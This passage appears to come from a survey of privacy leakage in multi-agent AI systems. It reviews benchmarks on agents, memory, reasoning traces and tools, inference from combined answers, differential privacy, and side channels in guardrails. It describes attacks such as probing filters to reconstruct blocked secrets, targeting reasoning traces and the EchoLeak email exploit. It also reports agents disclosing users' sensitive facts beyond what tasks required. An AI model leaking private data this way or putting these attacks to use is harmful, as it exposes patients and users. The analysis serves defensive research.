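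Ogundoyin and Ikram, who reused AgentLeak's scenarios, found that recall also depends on the channel. Before tuning, their detector, which looks for patterns and named items, found 85.3% of formatted identifiers in messages, but only 40.5% in memory writes and 39.2% in the data sent to tools. This fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's filter misses more identifiers when they stand alone. The detector's recall was lowest, at 36.0%, for facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or an internal note.

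### How far to trust the AgentLeak figures

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 41.7% of all traces leaked internally while the final answer was clean. Only 68.9% of traces leaked at all, so an audit of final answers would miss 41.7 / 68.9, or about 60%, of the traces that leak. They understate this share when they say that such audits miss 41.7% of violations.

The effect of attacks is harder to make sense of.

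| Attacker | Final answers | Messages | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A0) | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak (A1) | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong (A2) | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

In a smaller test of the four frameworks without attackers, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 68.8% in the main test. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but messages in that test leaked just as often without an attacker, so the difference must have another cause. They also attribute the high rate of leaks in final answers in the safeguard test to tasks that involve more disclosure, but such tasks should also produce more internal leaks, and they produced fewer. The rate of message leaks without an attacker could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 69%, depending on the tasks and the set-up.

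The reported attack success rate of 79.9% needs the same caution, because it counts any leak through any channel as a success. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attacker, so most of the leaks counted as successes would probably have happened anyway. Ogundoyin and Ikram likewise found that attacks had a statistically detectable but small effect.

The published rates also don't establish which of the paper's two rules for internal sharing the detector applied. If it applied the stricter rule, the 68.8% includes some data that the second agent needed.

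Ogundoyin and Ikram avoid this ambiguity by tracking one forbidden field per scenario. They kept the 485 scenarios in which at least two agents with different roles exchange messages, and found an unauthorised disclosure in 60.6% to 62.8% of them. AgentLeak's high rate is therefore unlikely to come only from its stricter rule. However, Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the forbidden field reached an unauthorised recipient in at least 84.3% of scenarios. The two results conflict, because by their own definitions this share can't exceed the share with any unauthorised disclosure. Their comparisons between set-ups are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

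### Whether sharing inside one organisation is a harm

El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that over-sharing between agents violates data minimisation even when a clinic owns both agents and the data never leaves its servers. They add that the extra copies can leak through a compromised agent, a careless log or overlong storage. They don't claim that every case is a breach, in which an unauthorised party obtains the data, but they argue that over-sharing alone may break data protection law. They accept that an organisation with fully trusted agents and secure logs may decide to tolerate it.

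The reply is reasonable, and clinics already apply the same principle to their staff. A billing clerk should not read a psychiatrist's notes, although both work for the same employer. Data that an assistant can access can also leak. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

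But the reply also limits what a clinic can learn from the 68.8%. A message that the software deletes a second later counts the same as one that goes to another company's model and stays in a log for a year. To estimate harm, the clinic would have to know who can read each channel and for how long, and AgentLeak doesn't record either.

### Tool calls and retrieved records

Leaks through tools are easier to recognise as harmful, because the tool often belongs to someone else. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this channel in 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o mini and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, with the other three models in between. Almost none of the final answers leaked sensitive data. Sensitive data appeared in logs even more often than in tool calls. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 85% for logs and 74% for tool calls,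 because the logs included the model's reasoning, which contained sensitive data even when the model didn't send it to the tool.

A tool can also leak in the other direction, when it returns private data that the agent then repeats. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) sets up both cases, along with leaks from memory and retrieved records, so that researchers can measure them the same way. One of its test systems is a medical agent that retrieves patients' records as worked examples to help it write code. The records are meant only to show the method, but the agent can still repeat the patient information in them.

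A model can reproduce protected records even when the question has nothing to do with them. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, did so in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. If the clinic's coordinator behaved this way, it could write out part of a medical record when a patient asked about parking.

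The most reliable way to measure a tool leak is to check what the tool received. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) uses simulated tools that log every value they are sent, including text in support tickets, internal notes and summaries for the next agent. It does not use an agent's own account of what it shared in scoring.

### Private data in reasoning traces

A model may leave a diagnosis out of its answer after writing it down in its reasoning. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Leaky Thoughts*, using 20 artificial user profiles of 26 fields each and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment. They asked the model whether it should share each field in a given situation. They also told it to replace personal data in its reasoning with placeholders, such as a tag marked "name" instead of the name.

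Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.4%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. When Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces by hand, about three quarters of the labels they assigned were for simple recall of one fact. For example, a model would begin by writing that the question concerned the user's age and that the user was 34.

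Longer reasoning reduced leaks in answers but put more private data in reasoning traces. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without an improper disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, while the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. The models also shared less of what they should have shared, so part of the improvement in answers came from sharing less overall.

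Models don't reliably keep their reasoning traces out of their answers, so a trace that might do no harm if it stayed private can leak. Green and colleagues found stray reasoning in 5.6% of answers on average, and in 26.4% for one model. They also found that an attacker who targeted the trace could obtain additional private data in about a quarter of cases.

Removing personal data from a model's reasoning trace can also make the model withhold information it should share. Green and colleagues stopped each model before it answered, replaced the personal data in its reasoning with placeholders and let it continue. The score for privacy in answers rose by 3 percentage points on average, while the share of appropriate fields that models correctly shared fell by 8. Privacy did not improve for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, apparently because they took the data from the original prompt instead.

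Green and colleagues tested only open models, because many companies hide their models' raw reasoning, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Results on newer open models are similar. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, from November 2026, covers four model families and reports that 3% to 49% of replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked data in the answer, the reasoning or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data did not significantly change how often any of them leaked it in their reasoning. Some models reasoned in English about German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searched for the original wording would have missed the translated data.

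### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. This persistent memory mixes facts from different parts of the user's life, and a fact that belongs in a letter to a doctor may be inappropriate in a letter to a landlord.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this with CIMemories, a set of 10 artificial people with about 147 remembered facts each. The model receives all the facts and a task, such as writing to a bank to apply for a loan. On average, a task requires about 7 of the facts, while about 84 would be inappropriate. The rest are unclear and don't count. There are two scores:

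- Violation is the share of a person's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where they are inappropriate.
- Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model includes, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Violation, five attempts per task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
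| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation score is cumulative, so it rises with use, much as false alarms add up along a chain of guardrails. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each of the 40 tasks raised it to 25.1%. The score would have reached about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵) if every fact had been equally likely to leak and the attempts had been independent, so some of the leaks in later attempts repeated earlier ones. Even a low leak rate per message can expose a lot of information over a year of emails, although it is spread over many recipients.

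The models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other disclosures were irrelevant, such as a message to a landlord about a lease that mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. With stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 revealed fewer improper facts but also left out more necessary ones.

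The labels are the weakest part of the benchmark. GPT-5 labeled which facts were appropriate by answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three answers agreed. GPT-5 may have scored relatively well partly because it produced the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that many labels are missing from the released data and that some memories make sense only when read together.

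*PrivacyAlign* (2026) had to generate new labels with GPT-5.5, which cost more than $500. On these labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.7% for violations and 60.1% for completeness. Because the labels changed, these scores can't be safely compared with the original table, where no model scored as well. Training can also reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model revealed about 26% of facts improperly after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge what suits each setting stayed below 5%.

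In CIMemories, the model only writes text. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) let Google's Gemini assistant send emails to third parties and checked the emails for facts from its memory that the user hadn't mentioned in that conversation. Gemini disclosed 59 facts, or 71% of those tested, at least once, including heavy drinking, a miscarriage and a family estrangement. It disclosed only 10% of identifiers. This was a small demonstration on one product, but because the facts went to outside recipients, these disclosures would be breaches in real use, not just excess internal sharing.

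### How the arrangement of agents changes leakage

Each new agent is another possible recipient of data, and the connections between agents determine which data can reach it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, gave one agent a private document and had another try to obtain its contents during ordinary teamwork. They varied the connections among four to six agents and let the agents exchange messages for up to ten rounds.

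With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the curious agent recovered 25.3% of the private items when every agent could talk to every other, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. Distance along the chain mattered most. These are the results when the agent with the document stood at one end:

| Steps between the two agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private items recovered | 21.8% | 13.5% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

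Most of the leakage happened in the first three rounds. Dates and places leaked most, while Social Security numbers and similar identifiers hardly leaked. With GPT-4o, every arrangement leaked about 5% or less, and the differences between arrangements were too small and uneven for a reliable ranking.

Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical arrangements, but Ogundoyin and Ikram's results don't always support hierarchies. They enlarged AgentLeak's two-agent system and counted how often the forbidden field reached an added agent. With seven agents and no attacker, the rate was 35.3% for a coordinator with six workers, 44.1% when every agent could talk to every other, and 49.9% for a hierarchy. The share of scenarios with any leak hardly changed, so the extra agents mainly increased the number of recipients.

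The software framework seems to explain much of the disagreement. Ogundoyin and Ikram got those results with LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read. They then repeated the test with AutoGen, where agents pass information in messages, and separated the hierarchies by distance.

| Field reached an added agent | Nearest added agent one step away | All added agents further away |
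|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| LangGraph | 55.9% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, a private fact travels further only if the agent in the middle repeats it, which often doesn't happen. In LangGraph, the fact stays in the shared state, so distance doesn't protect it. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that other differences between the frameworks may contribute. For the clinic, placing an extra agent between the coordinator and the insurance agent would probably help only if those two don't read from the same shared state.

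### Frameworks and models in 2026

El Yagoubi and colleagues found similar leak rates in the four frameworks they tested and concluded that the problem is common to the whole field. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared eight frameworks, all running the same model, and found much larger differences. Unauthorised disclosures occurred in 43.4% of recorded events for AutoGen and between 21% and 26% for LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, but in less than 0.7% for the other four, including Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) at 0.3%. Some of the low rates may overstate how well the frameworks protect private data. LlamaIndex, one of the four, reproduced checkable values correctly only 36% of the time, so it may sometimes have garbled private data instead of withholding it.

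AgentLeak's five models are also old, and not all newer models leak less. When Ogundoyin and Ikram varied the model in LangGraph, the forbidden field reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, depending on the arrangement, and in 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely passed on Social Security numbers, phone numbers or salaries, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. A detector that searches for formatted identifiers would therefore miss most of what Gemini leaks.

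The most current evidence comes from *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested 12 combinations of model and framework. These are four of them:

| Framework | Model | Leak rate, one run | Leak rate, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 96.4% |

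All four combinations completed at least 93% of ordinary tasks, so a high completion rate does not show that a system protects private information. Leakage depends on the combination of model and framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own framework. Google ADK had the lowest leak rate in Ogundoyin and Ikram's comparison but a very high one in this study, with a different model. The two studies count leaks differently, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a framework based on its score with another model. The clinic would need to test the exact combination it plans to use, and run each test several times, because many leaks would not show up in a single run.

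## Private facts inferred by combining harmless answers

A composed AI system can reveal a private fact that none of its components states. Someone can sometimes infer the fact by combining several harmless answers, much as someone can split a harmful task among several models. An agent that reads several records for one task can also infer a private fact by accident.

### How three answers can identify one person

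Suppose a hospital group has 100,000 patients, and one of them has posted an anonymous complaint about a psychiatric ward. An employee who wants to know who wrote it asks three of the group's agents about the author. One reveals that the author belongs to a programme for shift workers, which 1% of patients have joined. Another reveals the author's insurer, which covers 5% of patients, and a third reveals the suburb, where 2% of them live. Taken alone, these answers leave 1,000, 5,000 and 2,000 possible authors. If the three attributes are independent, the expected number of patients with all of them is

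100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1

Redacted text can identify people through the same multiplication, but here no component gave away more than one detail.

The employee still can't be certain with one expected match, because the author has all three attributes and, on average, about one other patient will share them by chance. If the employee picks at random from the patients who match, the guess will be right about 63% of the time. A fourth answer that fits only 10% of patients would raise this to 95%.

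An asker can also uncover a private fact by linking records from different answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents that hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. An asker who combines the answers learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and that he has no claims for a heart condition. The asker can infer that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart problem, although no agent has a record of that.

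Patil and colleagues define compositional privacy leakage as sensitive information that emerges only when someone combines the outputs of several agents, each harmless on its own. They write the private fact as s* = g(S), where S is everything the asker knows, including what they knew before the first question. The system can't observe that prior knowledge, so it can't be sure how close an asker already is to the private fact.

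### Why a check on single answers misses the problem

A guardrail that checks only the current answer must either allow it for everyone or block it for everyone. Suppose a clinic's agent says that Tuesday afternoons are for psychiatric appointments. That helps a patient who wants to book one. But someone who already knows that a colleague visits the clinic every Tuesday afternoon can infer that the colleague is probably in psychiatric treatment. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the risk depends on what each person already knows.

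Permissions for individual tools have the same weakness. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an assistant with permission to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of the four discloses on its own. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as unsolved. One reason is that agents find new sources as they work, so nobody can list all the possible combinations in advance.

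### Agents that combine records by accident

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The report, which goes to the user's manager, mentions that the user may be looking for another job.

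Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 artificial cases in which some combination of tool results supports a sensitive conclusion, but no single result does. The agent can complete each task without stating the conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results and 93.4% when it depended on five.

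Telling the models to include only what the task required helped only a little. With reasoning turned on, four of them disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of cases without this instruction and 69.8% with it. Training one model on examples of safe answers cut its disclosure rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases.

These rates don't show how often real assistants make such disclosures, because every case included clues to a sensitive conclusion in results that the agent needed for its task. An output filter is more likely to catch these disclosures than to stop a patient questioner, because the conclusion appears in the answer. But it would still have to judge whether the task called for that conclusion.

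An agent can also leak private facts through its web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested research agents that alternate between a company's private documents and the web. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, finds the answer in an internal document, and then includes that figure, 15%, in its next web search. An observer who sees only the web searches can infer that the retailer's online traffic grew by 15%.

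Gurung and colleagues looked for private facts that a language model could recover from the searches across the benchmark's 1,001 tasks. They then trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B, in two ways and compared the results on test tasks.

| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

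The privacy training scored each new batch of searches on what it revealed alone and what it added to earlier batches. The trained agent made more searches than the original but named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. A different model judged a sample of 100 tasks and found more leaks but a similar improvement, from 52.0% to 14.3%. The observer in this test sees every search in order, which is close to a worst case.

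### Defences against a patient questioner

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents can stop someone from deliberately piecing together a private fact. In 119 artificial scenarios, they divided the data among several agents so that no single agent could reveal the fact. They paired sensitive questions with benign ones that also required several agents' answers, so a defence couldn't score well by refusing everything. The test measures defence against an attacker who already knows which agents to ask and what to ask them, because the Qwen3-32B model acting as the attacker received a correct plan.

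They compared several defences, including these:

- **Reasoning alone:** the agent thinks step by step about the question and its own data.
- **List and history:** the agent also sees a list of sensitive combinations and the asker's earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** the agent also estimates what the asker has learned and whether the questions together are aimed at a sensitive combination.
- **Self-voting:** one agent makes the decision several times and refuses if any of its votes is to block.
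- **Joint decision:** the agents pool their histories with the asker and vote, and a single vote to block is enough.

The first figure in each cell below is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of benign scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
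| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Joint decision | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini offered no real protection. Qwen stopped 31.1% of sensitive attempts, but 31.1% of benign attempts also failed, and Gemini's failure rates for sensitive and benign attempts matched too. The attacker seems to have failed for the same ordinary reasons as a harmless user. In the results, Gemini blocked about 39% of sensitive attempts when it had the list and history, but the paper's abstract attributes that figure to reasoning alone.

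A history of earlier questions helps only if the model can use it. Adding the history to the list raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%, while Qwen's fell from 35.8% to 29.8%.

Agents using theory of mind blocked most attempts to infer sensitive information, but they also blocked more of the benign requests, partly because they intervened early. In one scenario, the attacker tried to find out who had taken company-funded flights to Honolulu. The theory-of-mind agents refused to give payment methods, personal details or approvals. The agents that made decisions jointly gave out the payment methods and withheld only the personal details and approvals, which was enough to keep the employee's identity private.

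Patil and colleagues conclude that joint decisions give the best balance, but the evidence is fairly weak because self-voting did almost as well without any pooling. Averaging the two figures in each cell puts joint decisions ahead of self-voting by only about 1 point for Qwen, 3 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5. With at most 119 scenarios, these differences could be due to chance. Even the best combination, Gemini with joint decisions, blocked the sensitive question and answered its benign partner in only 61.8% of pairs.

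All the defences except reasoning alone also depended on a list of sensitive combinations. A clinic would have to write that list itself and would probably miss some combinations.

### Keeping a record of disclosures

To stop someone from inferring a private fact by combining harmless answers, a system has to recognise the same asker across its components, track what each component has disclosed to them, and have a rule for when the combined disclosures reveal too much. A clinic can meet the first requirement by making patients log in. For the other two, it needs a record of disclosures that all its agents check before answering.

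Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, built a version for agents that rely on a cloud model. Software on the user's side gives the cloud model a simplified description of the user's files and keeps a disclosure budget for each item. Once the model uses up an item's budget, the software reveals nothing more about that item. In 60 test tasks, none of the sensitive items reached the cloud model, and the full set of protections made the results less than 2.2% worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still infer something from how the items are connected.

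It is less clear how far back a record has to go. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed agents' conversations for up to 20 turns and found that 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, with no sustained accumulation later. But they counted outright disclosures of protected values, whereas someone who assembles a fact from harmless answers could wait weeks between questions. A record that the clinic deleted every evening would then be of little use.

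An agent's accumulated record is itself sensitive. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) points out that the record can leak when the agent deals with outside services, or an intruder can obtain it. The study therefore measures privacy loss by how many of a user's attributes a language model can infer from the record. Patil and colleagues' joint decision creates a similar risk, because it brings together the answers that are dangerous in combination and shows them to every agent that votes.

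The clinic could reduce this risk by recording only the kinds of information each asker has received about a patient, not the values. An entry might list "insurer" and "suburb" without naming either. A separate component could hold the record and give the agents only a yes or no on whether they may answer. The record would still show who had asked about whom, so it would need strict access rules and a deletion date. It also couldn't cover what an asker learned elsewhere, such as the claims history that an insurer already holds.

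### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a system releases, whatever else the recipient knows. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess from two seemingly harmless totals that she is pregnant. Adding a small random amount to each total hides the increase.

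Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. The smaller it is, the less an output can reveal about whether the data came from x or x′.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* illustrates this with a survey that asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each person answers truthfully half the time and at random the other half. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those yeses are random. That leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or about 30%. The researcher learns the overall rate, but no single answer proves what that person's true answer is. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time.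 The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

### What a budget of 4 permits

When a system makes several releases about the same people, the budgets add up. If the clinic publishes three sets of statistics with budgets of 1, 1 and 2, the total is

1 + 1 + 2 = 4

Privacy losses add across releases because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If three releases can change the probability of an output by factors of at most e¹, e¹ and e², together they can change the probability of their combined outputs by a factor of at most e⁴. This rule holds even if different organisations make the releases without consulting each other, so it covers a case that checks on single answers miss.

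With a budget of 4, one person's data can make a given set of results up to e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. How much the results change an observer's belief depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose an insurer is trying to work out whether a patient has had depression.

| Insurer's belief beforehand | Highest possible belief, budget of 1 | Highest possible belief, budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|
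| 1% | 2.7% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 98.2% |

With a total of 4, an insurer with a mild suspicion could therefore become fairly confident. These are upper limits, and the insurer would usually learn much less. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the chance that all three releases reveal as much as the limit allows is at most one in eight. Many systems use a looser definition that ignores very unlikely outcomes, which gives lower totals over many releases.

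Software can enforce the limit. Teaching material from OpenDP, an open-source project, describes a filter that subtracts each query's privacy loss from the remaining budget and refuses any query whose loss would exceed what is left. If the clinic had set a limit of 4, the filter would refuse a fourth set of statistics.

The added noise makes the counts less accurate. With a total budget of 1, a single count needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the clinic divides the same budget equally among 100 counts, the standard deviation for each rises to about 141, which would make a monthly count of 40 knee patients useless.

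A vendor may describe its product as differentially private without making clear how large the privacy budget is. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make re-identification impossible. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on judging such promises. The budget also has to cover every step that uses the data, and even removing duplicate records beforehand can void the guarantee.

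### Why it suits statistics better than live tasks

Differential privacy works well when the result shouldn't depend much on any one person. The clinic could use it to publish waiting times, or to train a guardrail on patients' messages without letting any one patient's data affect the model much. It could also generate artificial records with a limited privacy budget. Agents could then search those records as often as they liked, because further use of a differentially private output uses no more of that budget.

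In a booking, by contrast, the message has to depend on the patient, because the insurer needs her exact policy number. Differential privacy limits how much more likely that message can be than if she had a different number. Suppose there are 100,000 possible policy numbers and the privacy budget is 4. The system can then be at most 55 times as likely to send a given number for a patient who has it as for one who doesn't. Averaged over all possible numbers, the chance of sending the right one is at most 55 in 100,000, or about one booking in 1,800. A larger budget would let more bookings succeed but would give up most of the protection.

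Yu and colleagues likewise consider differential privacy better suited to training and aggregate statistics than to the context an agent sends to a cloud model.

Many systems combine statistical queries with other tasks, so an agent might calculate a statistic, look up a patient and send a message in the same session. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note that the differential privacy budget has to cover the whole session, not each query separately. They also found no method for combining that budget with access permissions and protections for retrieved documents into a single guarantee. A clinic using such an agent could therefore quantify what its published statistics reveal about a patient, but not what they reveal together with the messages the agent sends.

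## Safeguards that reveal or collect data themselves

If a clinic counts only what its statistics and messages disclose, it misses what its safeguards disclose. A filter's behaviour depends on the data it protects, so someone who watches that behaviour can learn about the data. A guardrail also has to read the text it checks, so it is another recipient of that text.

### Four places where a filter gives information away

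A side channel lets someone learn private data from how a system behaves, such as when it blocks something or how long it takes, without receiving the data itself. Most earlier research had measured what a model leaks on its own. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied the filters around AI models and found four places where an outsider could learn significantly more by probing the filters than by probing the model alone.

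| Place | What the component does | What its behaviour can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes duplicates or suspicious examples | Whether a certain record was in the collected data |
| Preparing inputs | Cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary learned from training data | Rare words in the training data |
| Filtering outputs | Blocks replies that copy training text | Whether a certain passage was in the training data |
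| Filtering queries | Blocks requests that resemble earlier ones | What other users have sent |

Three of the four can support membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on psychiatric notes, for example, knowing that someone's note was among them reveals that the person was a psychiatric patient.

The vocabulary is probably the least worrying of the four. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, includes several Reddit usernames, presumably because they appeared often in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the entire vocabulary from outside, but needed about 820 million queries. This exposed little, since GPT-2 learned from public web pages. A vocabulary learned from medical records could contain a patient's unusual surname, but a hospital can avoid that by using one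 learned from public text.

### Filters that block copied text

Some products compare each reply with the training data and block exact copies. This filter is meant to protect privacy and copyright, but it can also reveal whether a passage was in the training data. If the filter blocks every exact copy, any passage that the product reproduces word for word can't have been in the data. If the product fails to produce a passage that the model would almost certainly have written, the filter probably blocked it, which suggests that the passage was in the data.

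Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with such a filter. They took dated changes to a popular open-source library and checked which ones Copilot would reproduce with the filter on. It could reproduce all the code they tested from after October 2021, so they inferred that GitHub had last collected training data around then. Other OpenAI models of the period had the same cutoff. Their results for earlier code included several errors, which they expected because the filter seems to match text only approximately. The date itself is harmless, but the result is worrying because the method worked on a commercial product whose filter GitHub had not described publicly.

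A second experiment shows that the filter can leak data that the model doesn't contain. The researchers added 1,000 private keys, the secret codes that computers use to prove their identity, to the list of text that a filter had to block. The language models behind the filter had never trained on those keys, but the researchers could still reconstruct about 90% of them from the filter's behaviour, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The success rate was almost identical for models of 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as one would expect if the leak came from the filter.

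The clinic could make the same mistake with its output guardrail. Suppose the guardrail catches stray medical details by comparing each draft reply with the patient's record. If she has depression, it would block a reply that mentions depression but pass one that mentions asthma, which would reveal her diagnosis to anyone who could prompt both replies. A guardrail that blocks every diagnosis, whether or not it is in her record, reveals nothing about her. It also blocks more harmless replies, but this matters little for an assistant that only books appointments.

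### Filters that compare users

People who try to fool an image classifier often send it many slightly different versions of one picture. One defence stores a fingerprint (a short code that similar pictures share) of every picture and rejects any new picture that is too close to an earlier one. It compares pictures from all users to catch people who spread their attempts over several accounts. As a result, a user whose first upload is rejected learns that somebody else has probably sent nearly the same picture.

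Debenedetti and colleagues tested this defence with 1,000 pictures that simulated users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, and told the two groups apart without error. Tools that store a model's replies to recognise its writing later have a similar weakness, because they can confirm what the model wrote for another user.

Comparing each user's requests only with one another would close the leak, but it would also miss anyone with several accounts. The service faces the same dilemma when people split a harmful task across accounts, as Sun and colleagues described. The researchers suggest that the filter could reject a picture only after a random number of similar ones, but they didn't test this compromise.

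These experiments are several years old, and many of them used small image classifiers. Most of the guardrails described earlier classify a message using fixed weights or a written policy, so the result for one patient's message doesn't depend on what another patient wrote. Isak and Dressman's Magnet merges conversations, but only those of a single user. The danger would return if a service responded to split requests by pooling all users' histories and using them to decide what to refuse.

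If the second check in a cascade of guardrails delays the reply, the user can tell that the first check found the request suspicious. This reveals more about the guardrail's threshold than about anyone's private data, but it could help someone get past the guardrail.

### Removing duplicates before training

Developers remove duplicates from training data partly for privacy, since a model is much more likely to memorise text it sees many times. But removing duplicates makes whether one record is kept depend on another. If someone can add a record to the data and later tell whether it was kept, they learn whether a matching record was already there.

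Debenedetti and colleagues measured the effect on models trained to classify small photographs. The table shows the share of target photos in the training data that the best attack identified when allowed one false identification per 10,000 photos outside it.

| How the software removed duplicates | Photos identified |
|---|---|
| No removal | 6.3% |
| Exact copies, keeping one | 40.9% |
| Near-copies, keeping one | 90.4% |
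| Exact copies, keeping none | 98.0% |

Keeping one copy of each exact duplicate more than halves the leak compared with removing every copy. The attacker must also be able to put records into the training data. This is easy when a developer collects pages from the open web, but much harder with a clinic's internal files, unless the clinic trains on messages that patients send.

Defences against tampering can have the same flaw. In federated learning, several organisations or devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their records. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates look too similar, because one person may be running them all. A participant whose own influence drops can therefore suspect that someone with similar data is taking part. In a test with five simulated participants holding 90 face photos each, an attack using this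 signal determined whether a particular participant was present with 85% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Without the signal, accuracy was 67.5%, even though the cut-off for that comparison was chosen using the results. The test was tiny, but it suggests that a measure meant to make shared training safer can weaken privacy.

### How removing duplicates can void a privacy guarantee

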